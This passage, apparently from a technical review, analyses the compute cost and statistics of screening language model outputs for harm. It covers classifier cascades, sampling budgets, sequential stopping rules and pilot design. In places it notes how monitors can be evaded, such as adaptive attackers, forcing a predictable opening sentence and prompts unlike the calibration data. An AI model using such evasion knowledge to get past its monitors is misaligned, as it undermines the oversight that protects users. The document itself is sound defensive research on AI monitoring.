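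SENTRY requires little computation, since it uses ten tokens and a small similarity model, but it cannot run on text alone because it needs the token probabilities. Rubenbauer and colleagues report a clear separation between jailbreaks and other prompts on several models, and they acknowledge weaknesses on specific models and against attackers who adapt. Their larger test had only 200 harmless prompts, so even if it produced no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be 1.5%. Some of their attacks inserted random color words into the request, which may make the model's responses unusually uncertain, and a fluently written attack might not have this effect. An attacker could also dictate the first sentence of the answer, which would make the first ten tokens highly predictable.

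### What developers report about production systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the cost of screening real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. It estimates the system's cost by counting the tokens each classifier would process for 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers from Anthropic's chat service. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, raised compute costs by 23.7% and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

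Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. The table shows compute relative to their version of the older design, which is set at 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
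| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The two designs that use the least compute are cascades, in which a lightweight screen reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. If that classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the screen uses s, and the screen passes on a share e of exchanges, the average is s + e. In the third design, s was about a third and e about 10%, so the average was 0.43, and the screen accounted for 77% of it. Replacing the small classifier used as the screen with a probe removed most of the remaining compute, and the probe passed on only about 5.5% of traffic.

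Only part of the savings came from the cascade. The third design cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer version of the large classifier with more efficient software would have cost three times less even without a screen.

Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute for serving Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the 3.5 in the table, which is a percentage of the older classifiers' compute, not the model's. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller drop of about a third from the older design, and slightly more refusals than in the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic that the final system scored without acting on its verdicts. It is the share of all queries the system would have refused, and some of those refusals may have been of harmful queries.

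The evidence that the final design is also the most robust is weak. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against it. At the rate they found them in the third design, they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck.

Google DeepMind uses a similar cascade. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, summarising *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), write that a probe on the Gemini model passes about 8% of traffic to a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They add that the combination is more accurate than Flash alone and costs about a fiftieth as much. Sending 8% of traffic to Flash alone should cost 8% as much as sending all of it, so the two figures probably refer to different settings. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

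OpenAI screened all traffic to its GPT-5 reasoning models for biological misuse in two stages. A fast classifier recognised the topic, then a reasoning model decided whether the user could see the response. OpenAI's slower checks sometimes run in the background to avoid delay, so a verdict may come after the user has read the answer.

None of these accounts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentions drawing several generations per user prompt for screening, though some developers may do it, since they do not publish every detail of their safeguards. The published designs save compute by running even a single compute-intensive check on only a small share of traffic. Routinely sampling three or ten answers would take far more compute than any of these designs. It would also undo much of the progress on false alarms. If Anthropic's final system flagged each harmless generation independently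 with a probability of 0.05%, the ANY rule with ten generations would flag 0.5% of harmless prompts, more than the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues say limited the use of the original system.

Developers use repeated attempts in tests before release, when no user is waiting. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra estimates that 8.5% of attacks using instructions hidden in outside material succeeded across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor.

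## Experiments with budgets that vary by prompt

An operator whose budget does not allow ten generations for every prompt may still be able to draw ten for some. The simplest method is to draw them one at a time and stop at the first flag. This always gives the same verdict as the ANY rule with the full budget, because later generations cannot undo a flag.

The monitor draws generation j only if the detector passed the first j − 1. If each generation is flagged with probability q, this happens with probability (1 − q)^(j−1). Summing these probabilities over a budget of k gives the average number of draws stated earlier, [1 − (1 − q)^k]/q. With a budget of ten, a harmless prompt still takes 9.6 draws on average, so the rule saves almost no draws on ordinary traffic.

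Other voting rules can stop as soon as the remaining generations cannot change the verdict. A rule that requires two flags in ten can clear a prompt after nine unflagged generations. One that requires six can clear it after five, which halves the number of generations for most harmless prompts. But it can stop that early only because it also clears prompts that produce harmful answers in a minority of generations.

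Two or three harmless-looking answers are too few to clear a prompt, because a monitor that clears prompts after n unflagged generations misses at least (1 − q)^n of the risky ones. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, the risky prompts have q = 0.188, so missing no more than 10% of them takes 12 generations. Each unflagged generation multiplies the odds that a prompt is risky by 0.812/0.99, or 0.82, so three of them lower the probability only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,800. To use far fewer generations, the monitor needs other information about which prompts deserve more sampling.

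### A cheap screen before further sampling

In a two-stage design, a cheap screen examines every prompt and passes a share e of them on for further sampling. If the delivered answer counts as the first of the k generations, then

average budget = 1 + e(k − 1)

If the screen passes a share s of the risky prompts on to the detector, and the two make unrelated mistakes, the ANY rule catches a share s[1 − (1 − q)^k] of all risky prompts.

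Suppose the screen passes 90% of the 1,000 risky prompts and 5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, so e is about 5.1%. The table counts only the verdicts on prompts, not the separate check of each delivered answer.

| Design | Average generations per prompt | Risky prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANY of 3, all prompts | 3 | 465 | 29,671 | 1.5% |
| ANY of 10, all prompts | 10 | 875 | 95,522 | 0.9% |
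| Screen, then ANY of 10 | 1.5 | 788 | 4,776 | 14% |
| Screen, then ANY of 40 | 3.0 | 900 | 16,535 | 5% |
| Screen, then 3 of 40 | 3.0 | 889 | 374 | 70% |

With ten generations at the second stage, the screen reduces sampling by 85% and false alarms by 95%, but the monitor catches 88 fewer risky prompts. With a budget averaging three generations per prompt, the operator could instead draw 40 for each prompt that passes the screen. The monitor could then require three flags and still catch nearly all of the 900 risky prompts that remain, though no second stage can recover the 100 that the screen rejected.

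The last row is probably too optimistic. Harmless prompts that pass the screen tend to look dangerous, such as questions about poisons, and the detector may make more mistakes on their answers. If its false alarm rate on those answers were 5% instead of 1%, the 3-of-40 rule would raise about 16,000 false alarms.

A screen for an audit has to recognise risky prompts even when the first answer is a refusal. Using the same detector on the first answer as a screen would pass only 18.8% of the risky prompts, because most of their answers are harmless. Two-stage classifiers in production avoid this problem because they mainly check the answer a user is about to receive.

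One option is to train a model to predict how many generations a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe one, as Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) did in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B the first halves of about 99,000 sentences and had a toxicity classifier label its completions, about 30 million in all, with 500 for each training prompt. They then calibrated the predictions on other prompts, so that at least 90% of new prompts should reach the predicted number of generations without an unsafe one.

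During calibration, Davidov and colleagues also varied the budget by prompt, giving each prompt either its full predicted number of generations or none. A smaller number could not show whether the prediction held, and a larger one would have been wasteful. They chose which prompts to sample at random, and the software corrected for the known selection probabilities. They had to fix every budget before sampling began, because changing it in response to the outputs would have invalidated the guarantee. With this allocation, the share of prompts that reached the predicted number stayed close to 90% at every budget they tested.

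In deployment, the method needs one call to the predictor and no extra generations. An operator could sample only the prompts with low predictions and skip the rest. But the 90% guarantee may not hold for the skipped prompts, because it is an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a group chosen for its high or low predictions. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration data, and attackers have reason to write prompts that don't.

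### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Evaluators usually want to know how often a model succeeds or fails across a whole test, so they can stop sampling when their estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that automates this. After each batch of results, optstop computes a credible interval (97% by default), a range that contains the true rate with that probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. It stops sampling a prompt, or a whole group of prompts, once the interval is narrow enough. It can also stop when the interval's width has levelled off.

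Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 items and ten trials of each. The software ran every trial and recorded when it would have stopped, with a target width of 0.05. Stopping at those points would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores would have differed from the full results by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share skipped was largest for continuous scores. For yes-or-no results, the closest match to a verdict of harmful or harmless, it ranged from 59% to 84%.

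The nine settings covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, but none measured safety, and the lowest score was about 5%. A model that gives harmful answers once in 1,000 attempts would be a much harder case, because an interval can become narrow before any harmful answer has appeared.

An evaluator who stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough would stop soonest when no harmful answer has appeared, which is when missing one matters most. As a simplified example, suppose the evaluator is estimating a single harm rate and starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If no generation is harmful, the 97% interval after n generations runs from zero to 1 − 0.03^(1/(n+1)). It becomes narrower than 0.05 after only 68 generations, compared with about 1,880 if half of the generations are harmful. But a model with a harm rate of 1% has a 50% chance of producing 68 harmless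 generations in a row.

Optstop therefore has a caution factor. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In the simplified calculation, this raises the number of harmless generations needed from 68 to 348. A harm rate of 1% would then go unnoticed only 3% of the time, though a rate of 0.1% would still go unnoticed 71% of the time.

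The nine settings never triggered the caution factor, because all of their scores were above 1%. Pilditch tested the factor on synthetic data in an appendix. In the hardest case, the intended success rate was 1% and the actual rate in the data was 0.65%.

| Caution factor | Trials before stopping, of 2,000 | Estimated rate (actual 0.65%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra caution) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 910 | 0.8% |
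| 10 or 50 | 1,590 to 1,920 | slightly more accurate |

The fivefold factor made the estimate much more accurate and still saved over half of the trials. But the test applied the factor below a limit of 10%, while the default limit is 1%. Without the factor, the estimate was 2.7% when sampling stopped. If the software compares that estimate with the limit, the factor would not have switched on in time under the default setting. An evaluator looking for rare harm should probably raise the limit, as Pilditch did.

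Two other features make unmodified optstop unsuitable for finding rare harm. To keep its calculations stable, the group-level model restricts each prompt's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it cannot represent a harm rate of one in 10,000. The software can also stop before it has tried every prompt. In one setting it would have stopped after 54 trials, leaving at least 146 of the 200 prompts untested. Stopping early is reasonable for estimating an average, but a monitor has to reach a verdict on each prompt.

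Sampling each prompt only until its estimated failure rate settles is also risky. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment as Broadwater's study, suggests this approach. But a prompt with a harm rate of 1% has an 82% chance of showing no harm in its first 20 responses, and its estimate would then look stable at zero.

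Evaluators can also vary the budget by choosing which prompt to sample next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to count the prompts on which a model behaves as desired more often than a chosen rate. Their method keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt's rate of desired behavior and updates it after every generation. It then samples the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty in the count.

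The method needed 43% to 44% fewer generations than even sampling on two tests of AI agents, and over 50% fewer on a test that compares the answers of two chat models. It had little advantage on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The model, GPT-4o mini, refused nearly all of them, so their distributions stayed almost identical and the method had little basis for sampling some requests more than others. Kher and colleagues call this an informative negative result. It is more relevant to safety screening than the large savings on the other tests, because a well-trained model will refuse most harmful requests in the first few generations.

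### Stopping when the answers agree

Developers who use majority voting on reasoning problems can save compute by stopping sampling once one answer is clearly ahead. *ConSol* (2025) applies a classical sequential test to the two most frequent answers and stops sampling when there is strong enough evidence that one is more likely than the other.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, also use information about how concentrated a model's answers usually are. If most earlier questions had one dominant answer, a short run of agreement on a new question is stronger evidence. Their method counts the two most frequent answers separately, groups the rest together and stops when the leading answer is probably the model's most common one. They prove that grouping the rest requires no more samples than the full calculation as the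 required confidence approaches 100%, provided the true distribution of answers is known.

In a simulation with eight possible answers, the method used about 27% fewer generations than an older method without prior information, at similar accuracy. With a required confidence of 99%, the new method averaged 18.07 generations and found the most common answer 99.2% of the time. The older method, set to 95%, averaged 24.64 generations and found it 99.5% of the time. When the older method was also set to 99%, it averaged 44.07 generations, but comparing the methods at that setting overstates the saving because the older method was more accurate than required.

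Huang and colleagues then used recorded answers to a set of commonsense questions and learned typical distributions from other questions in the set. At 99% confidence, the average number of generations fell from 12.0 to 9.1 for Llama 3.1 405B and from 7.6 to 5.1 for GPT-4o mini. At 95% confidence, the method stopped after a single answer for two of the three models, because most questions had one dominant answer.

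A safety monitor that used this rule would often stop after one refusal for the same reason. When there are only two possible answers, and the more common one has a known probability p₁, the rule stops once one answer leads by

ln[(1 − δ)/δ] / ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)], rounded up

δ is the accepted chance of error. For a prompt that elicits harm 20% of the time, p₁ is 0.8, and with δ = 5% a lead of three is enough. Three harmless answers in a row would end the sampling, with the correct conclusion that the prompt usually gets a harmless answer. The savings come from the same shortcut that makes majority voting unsuitable for finding rare harm. The semantic-entropy estimator of Ciosek and colleagues, which also varies its budget by prompt, can likewise settle on a low score after a run of refusals.

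BEACON (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a method for finding the best answer instead of the most common one. A separate model gives each answer a quality score. After at least three answers, BEACON estimates how much further sampling is likely to improve the best score, and stops when the expected gain is smaller than a threshold set by the operator. The table compares it with always drawing 32 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

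| Model | Average answers, maths | Accuracy, BEACON / 32 answers | Average answers, chat | Win rate, BEACON / 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.8 | 32.8% / 33.4% | 14.5 | 23.5% / 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5 | 54.0% / 55.2% | 7.8 | 33.5% / 36.0% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 5.0 | 94.8% / 95.5% | 4.0 | 92.8% / 94.0% |

BEACON used between an eighth and half as many answers and lost at most 2.5 percentage points. Drawing answers one at a time makes users wait, so Wan and colleagues also tried batches. With Llama on maths problems, batches of eight were 2.85 times as fast as single draws but raised the average number of answers from 15.8 to 19.4.

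An auditor could adapt BEACON to find the worst answer by scoring harmfulness and searching for the highest score. But the method assumes that scores follow a normal curve, whereas a typical harmful request might produce a long run of refusals and an occasional dangerous answer. If the first three answers are refusals with nearly identical scores, BEACON will estimate almost no gain from a fourth and stop. This would happen about half the time for a prompt with a harm rate of 20%. The original quality scores would not work either, because BEACON replaces extremely low scores with the average when it updates its estimates, and those scores might belong to the harmful answers.

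### Sequential tests of safety monitors

Researchers have applied sequential tests directly to safety monitors, but the clearest examples don't sample the model's generations repeatedly. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) repeatedly ask a judge for a verdict on a fixed text. The judge can label the text safe, unsafe or in need of escalation. The software keeps asking until one label is clearly the most frequent. If the budget runs out first, the software passes the text to a second judge, then a third and finally a person.

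On 161 texts about suicide and self-harm, this system wrongly flagged 9.5% of the safe ones, compared with 15.9% for a single verdict. The two methods missed similar shares of the unsafe texts. The false-alarm rates would be consistent with 6 and 10 errors among 63 safe texts, so the improvement may come from about four texts. Both rates exclude texts that the system sent to a person.

The test is far from economical. It drops a label when its estimated frequency, plus a margin of error w, falls below the leader's estimate minus w. After T calls for each of the three labels,

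w = √[ln(12T²/δ) / (2T)]

With δ = 5%, even if the judge gives the same label every time, the algorithm needs 24 calls per label before w falls below one half. It makes separate calls for each of the three labels, for a total of 72, although one call could update all three frequencies. These calls establish the label the judge usually gives, which may still be wrong.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential tests to a single answer or conversation as it unfolds. A guard model scores the text for safety at each step. The simplest monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. More complex monitors learn how scores develop in safe and unsafe cases and combine the evidence from successive steps. In tests on toxic or dangerous content, the simple monitor caught more unsafe cases than the complex ones on one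 data set and fewer on the other, and it raised its alarms earlier on both. The quality of the guard's scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. With a guard trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all unsafe answers, but with a general-purpose guard they caught less than 80% of unsafe conversations.

Their way of choosing the threshold could also work for repeated generations. They use labelled examples to find the most sensitive threshold for which

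[n/(n + 1)] × (share of safe examples with any alarm) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of safe examples and ε is the target false alarm rate. An operator could treat the k generations for one prompt as the steps of a single example. The threshold would then limit the false alarm rate across all k generations, even if the detector repeats its mistakes on the same prompt. A target of 0.1% would require at least 999 harmless prompts, each sampled k times. Schirmer and colleagues did not test this use. The false alarm guarantee holds only on average and for traffic similar to the safe examples.

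An auditor who decides after every generation whether to continue needs a different guarantee, because the ANY rule will flag every harmless prompt if sampling goes on long enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests based on e-processes. An e-process is a running score whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, whatever stopping rule the auditor uses. Under that hypothesis, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α.

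For the example detector, the hypothesis could be that the prompt is harmless. The score starts at 1. Each flagged generation multiplies it by 0.188/0.01, or 18.8, and each unflagged one by 0.82. Flagging the prompt when the score reaches 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, even if the auditor never stops sampling. Two flags in the first eight generations are enough to reach 100, as are three in the first 24. The 1% limit assumes that the detector's false alarm rate is at most 1% on each harmless prompt, so it fails for prompts on which the detector is repeatedly wrong.

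A risky prompt takes about 12 generations or more on average to reach a score of 100. Most harmless prompts never reach it, and the auditor still has to decide when to stop sampling them.

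## Choosing a budget for screening in deployment

An operator should decide what the monitor is for before choosing a sampling budget. One generation is usually enough to stop harmful answers from reaching users, and any extra money is better spent on the detector. If the operator also wants to find prompts that can elicit harm, more generations may be worth the cost, depending mainly on how common harm is, how valuable it is to catch such a prompt and how serious a false alarm is.

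### More samples or a better detector

Suppose a monitor withholds the delivered answer if the detector flags any of k generations. A harmful answer then reaches the user only if the model produces it, the detector misses it and the detector also passes the other k − 1 generations:

chance that a harmful answer gets through = p(1 − r)(1 − q)^(k−1)

As before, q = pr + (1 − p)f is the flag rate per generation. With p = 0.2, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the chance that a harmful response gets through is 2.0% with one generation and 1.3% with three. Raising recall to 0.99 lowers it to 0.2% with a single generation. The original detector would need about 12 generations to match that, and it would flag 11% of harmless prompts instead of 1%.

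Extra generations help even less when harm is rare, because the other answers to the prompt are nearly always harmless. At p = 0.01, three generations lower the chance only from 0.100% to 0.096%, while the better detector lowers it to 0.010%.

The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes on different generations are independent. Suppose instead that the detector catches every harmful answer to 90% of prompts and none to the other 10%. Its recall is still 0.9, but at p = 0.2 sampling three generations lets through 1.97%, almost as much as sampling one.

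A recall of 0.99 may be out of reach, but large improvements are possible. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected answers to about 6,000 prompts from seven open models. A language model judged 3.66% of the answers harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B read each answer with its prompt, and fine-tuning raised its recall on the test set from 44.6% to 87.6% and its precision from 17.4% to 74.9%. These figures imply that its false alarm rate fell from 7.8% to 1.1%.

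At p = 0.2, the fine-tuned guard would let a harmful answer through 2.5% of the time with one generation. The original guard would need about ten generations to match this, and would then flag 56% of harmless prompts. The improvement would probably be smaller on real traffic, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. Part of the improvement came from learning the researchers' definition of harm, which differed from the guard's original one. But most operators have their own definition too, so they could benefit from fine-tuning in the same way.

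A better detector need not use more compute. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guards on the same data with and without written reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. A small model without reasoning matched a guard built on a much larger model, used about a hundredth of the compute, and had far higher recall at a low false alarm rate. But the small model reads at most 512 tokens, so it would have to check a long answer in pieces.

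Even a fairly elaborate detector costs little compared with extra generations. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that Anthropic's classifiers add roughly 1% to the compute for serving the model. Two extra generations added 91% to the cost in the earlier price example.

### When another generation is worth its cost

In an audit of prompts under the ANY rule, the operator can compare what one more generation would gain with what it would cost. Let b be the share of prompts that are risky, V the value of catching one, L the loss from a false alarm and c the cost of a generation and its detector call. After k generations, another is worth drawing if

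b·q(1 − q)^k·V > c + (1 − b)·f(1 − f)^k·L

The left side is the chance that the prompt is risky and gets its first flag from the new generation, multiplied by the value of the catch. The right side is the cost of the generation plus the expected loss from a first false alarm on a harmless prompt. As k grows, the left side shrinks faster than the right because q is larger than f, so the operator can stop at the first k where the inequality fails.

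For a general chatbot, take b = 0.001, p = 0.2, r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, as in the earlier million-prompt example. Each further generation costs at least 1.1 cents at the prices used earlier. Suppose a catch is worth $50 and a false alarm costs 50 cents. A second generation then gains 0.8 cents per prompt on average but costs at least 1.6 cents, including false alarms, so the best budget is one generation per prompt.

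This result holds for any p. Since q(1 − q) is never more than a quarter, a second generation could gain at most 1.25 cents. The value of a catch matters much more. If it were $200 instead of $50, the best budget at p = 0.2 would be five generations.

Cutting the extra answers short would reduce c. Mishra and colleagues gave their fine-tuned classifiers only the first 30% of each answer, and PR-AUC was still about 85% to 95% of its value on full answers. At that length, a second generation for the chatbot would cost 0.9 cents including false alarms, still slightly more than it gains.

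A medical service might have far fewer risky prompts but much more to lose from each. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is risky, with p = 0.02, a catch is worth $20,000, and a false alarm takes $5 of a clinician's time. The operator uses a strict threshold, with r = 0.7 and f = 0.001. The best budget is 43 generations, which would catch 48% of the risky prompts, flag 4.2% of the harmless ones and add about 46 cents to the cost of each prompt.

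The best budget for screening in deployment is very sensitive to p. The table keeps the other inputs the same and assumes the service has to produce the first generation anyway.

| Harm rate of risky prompts | Best budget | Risky prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 98% |
| 20% | 19 | 94% |
| 5% | 42 | 79% |
| 2% | 43 | 48% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.8% |

As the harm rate p falls, the best budget first rises, because it takes more generations to reveal harm. It then drops sharply to one, because each further generation is so unlikely to reveal harm that it is not worth drawing. The best budget is 43 generations at a harm rate of 2% but only one at 1%, so an operator who cannot distinguish these rates cannot tell which budget to use.

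An operator who is unsure of p should average the left side of the inequality over the plausible values. If 20%, 2% and 0.2% are equally likely, the best budget is 18 generations per prompt. Using the average harm rate of 7.4% instead would give about 35.

The value of catching a prompt can also depend on its harm rate p. If N more people will each send the prompt once, and each harmful answer does damage H, catching it prevents about N·p·H of damage. Prompts with low harm rates are then both harder to find and less valuable to catch. But an attacker who keeps trying until the model gives a harmful answer will eventually do damage H at any harm rate above zero, so the value of catching the prompt does not fall with p.

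A false alarm rate of 0.1% may also be too optimistic for medicine. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in medical AI, tested two language models as prompt classifiers. The better one missed 0.86% of the harmful prompts but flagged 16% of the harmless ones, and the other missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. The 100 harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe requests worded to look dangerous, so ordinary patients' questions would probably cause fewer false alarms. But if an output detector flagged 16% of harmless answers, the first generation would cost 80 cents per prompt in false alarms and gain only about 35 cents. The operator would have to fix the detector before considering a larger budget.

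### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

The operator can estimate p, r and f by sampling many generations for each prompt in a small set. A random sample of traffic gives the false alarm rate and the typical answer length, but if one prompt in 1,000 is risky, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one risky prompt. The operator therefore needs a separate set of suspicious prompts, perhaps a few hundred with 50 generations each, and has to weight the combined results by how common each kind of prompt is in real traffic.

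The pilot should use the same temperature as the service. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in the results. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of answering each one correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In a safety pilot, greedy decoding could make a prompt with a 20% harm rate look completely safe.

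People should then check the flagged generations and a random sample of the unflagged ones, which the operator needs to estimate recall. At p = 0.2 and r = 0.9, about 2.5% of unflagged generations are harmful, so a sample of 400 would contain about ten misses. For prompts with lower harm rates, the sample has to be larger to contain as many.

More than one person should label the responses, because two people's labels can give quite different harm rates. Two people labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs for Mishra and colleagues and agreed on 92.6% of them, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, which would give estimated harm rates of 15% and 10%. The operator should settle such disagreements before using the labels to estimate p, r or f.

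Next, the operator plots recall against k at a fixed false alarm rate. For each k, the operator sets the threshold so that the monitor flags, for example, 0.1% of harmless prompts, then measures the share of risky prompts it catches. Random subsets of the 50 generations can simulate smaller budgets, as long as each prompt keeps the same label at every k. If the curve is flat, the detector is probably repeating its mistakes, and extra generations are a waste. If the curve rises, the operator can use the inequality to decide how many generations to sample.

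The threshold also needs checking on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that several of their classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also ran their final system on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. An operator can run a similar trial to count flags before they affect users.

Pilditch's Optstop software can save generations in a pilot by moving them from prompts with clear results to those with uncertain results. Its intervals warrant some caution, because in simulations with moderate differences between items, its 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

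A new model requires a new pilot because harm rates differ between models. Of the 6,000 prompts that Mishra and colleagues used, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. Chance may explain part of the small overlap, since each model answered each prompt once. Even a prompt with a 50% harm rate on every model would draw harmful answers from all seven less than 1% of the time. But the models' average harm rates also differed, from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

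The operator should also repeat the pilot after a change in temperature, traffic or the detector's instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four versions of the instructions for a language model that looked for malicious commands hidden in outside material. Depending on the version, the model caught between 11% and 93% of these commands, and its false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the most sensitive version, the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one data set, so even an accurately measured average can be far from the rate for a particular kind of traffic.

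### Many prompts once or a few prompts often

An auditor with a fixed total number of generations has to choose between testing more prompts and testing each prompt more often. For estimating the average harm rate, one generation from each of many prompts is the most precise choice, as explained earlier, and a formula from Miller shows how much precision repetition costs. With n prompts and k generations each,

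variance of the estimate = [variance between prompts + (average variance within a prompt)/k] / n

If n·k is fixed, doubling k leaves the within-prompt part of the variance unchanged and doubles the between-prompt part.

The table applies the formula to 1,500 generations, assuming that harm rates follow the earlier Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average harm rate of 9.1%.

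| Prompts | Generations per prompt | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 75 | 20 | 1.58 |

If the auditor has only 300 prompts, sampling five generations per prompt instead of one reduces the typical error from 1.66 points to 0.98, but no number of generations can reduce it below 0.71.

Sampling many answers per prompt is especially useful for comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by about 8 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable with one answer per problem. Averaging over many answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points. An operator comparing two models on a fixed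 set of harmful requests could see a similar benefit if the same requests tend to elicit harmful answers from both.

Some measurements need repetition even when new prompts are plentiful. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best split of a budget between items and repeats for a measure of judges' behaviour. The noise in that measure includes a term that shrinks with the square of the number of repeats. If that term averages B/k² after k repeats and the variance between items is S², the formula implies that the best number of repeats is √B/S, whatever the total budget. A disagreement score should behave similarly, because it compares pairs of answers.

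The best split for finding risky prompts is different again. The next table shows three ways to divide a million generations, using the inputs for the general chatbot.

| Use of the generations | Risky prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 prompts once | 188 | 9,990 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 prompts, ANY of 10 | 88 | 9,552 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 prompts, 2 of 10 | 59 | 426 | 12% |

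Testing a million prompts once catches more than twice as many risky prompts as the ANY rule with ten generations each, and raises about as many false alarms. But an auditor with few reviewers may prefer to draw ten generations and require two flags, because this catches nearly a third as many risky prompts and raises less than a twentieth as many false alarms.

Broadwater's comparison of shallow and deep testing does not settle how to divide a fixed number of generations among prompts, because the deep test used far more generations than the shallow one. The deep test used about 38,000 per model, enough to test more than 12,000 prompts three times each.

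### What the published recommendations measured

Published budgets range from one generation to 10,000, largely because researchers were answering different questions.

| Source | Generations per prompt | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and Gowda | 3 | How many more prompts showed harm as k rose from 1 to 5 |
| Larsen, at one temperature | 1 to 5 | How often a small sample had the same majority label as five responses |
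| Larsen, across temperatures | 10 | How often a small sample had the same majority label as 20 responses |
| Broadwater | 20 to 100 | How often each prompt led to a failure |
| Angell and colleagues | 10,000, or 500 to 1,000 with importance sampling | How likely a harmful answer was, including very rare ones |

The table may overstate the case for five generations per prompt. Larsen drew only five responses at each temperature, so the data cannot show whether the majority of five would match the majority of a larger sample.

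None of these budgets was chosen by weighing correct detections against false alarms at a realistic base rate, so an operator cannot simply adopt one for screening. They are more useful for planning other tests. A few generations can show what a model usually does with a prompt, dozens can give a rough failure rate, and thousands may be needed before release if harm would be serious even when very rare.

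### Users who ask again

When a user resends a prompt after a refusal, the monitor also checks the new answer, so each attempt gives it another chance to detect the user. The operator has to produce and check these answers anyway, and can use them as extra samples without generating more. Retries are therefore a weaker reason to sample many generations in advance than they may seem.

How much this helps depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a user sends a prompt with p = 0.2 repeatedly, and r = 0.9 and f = 0.01. If the monitor only withholds flagged answers, the user has an 18% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. If the operator also stops the user after the first flag, the chance of ever receiving one, however many attempts the user is willing to make, is

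p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + q]

The next table compares the original monitor with one that samples three generations per attempt and one with a better detector.

| Monitor | Harmful answer within ten attempts, if flags only block answers | Harmful answer ever, if the first flag stops the user |
|---|---|---|
| One generation, r = 0.9 | 18% | 9.6% |
| Three generations, r = 0.9 | 12% | 2.8% |
| One generation, r = 0.99 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

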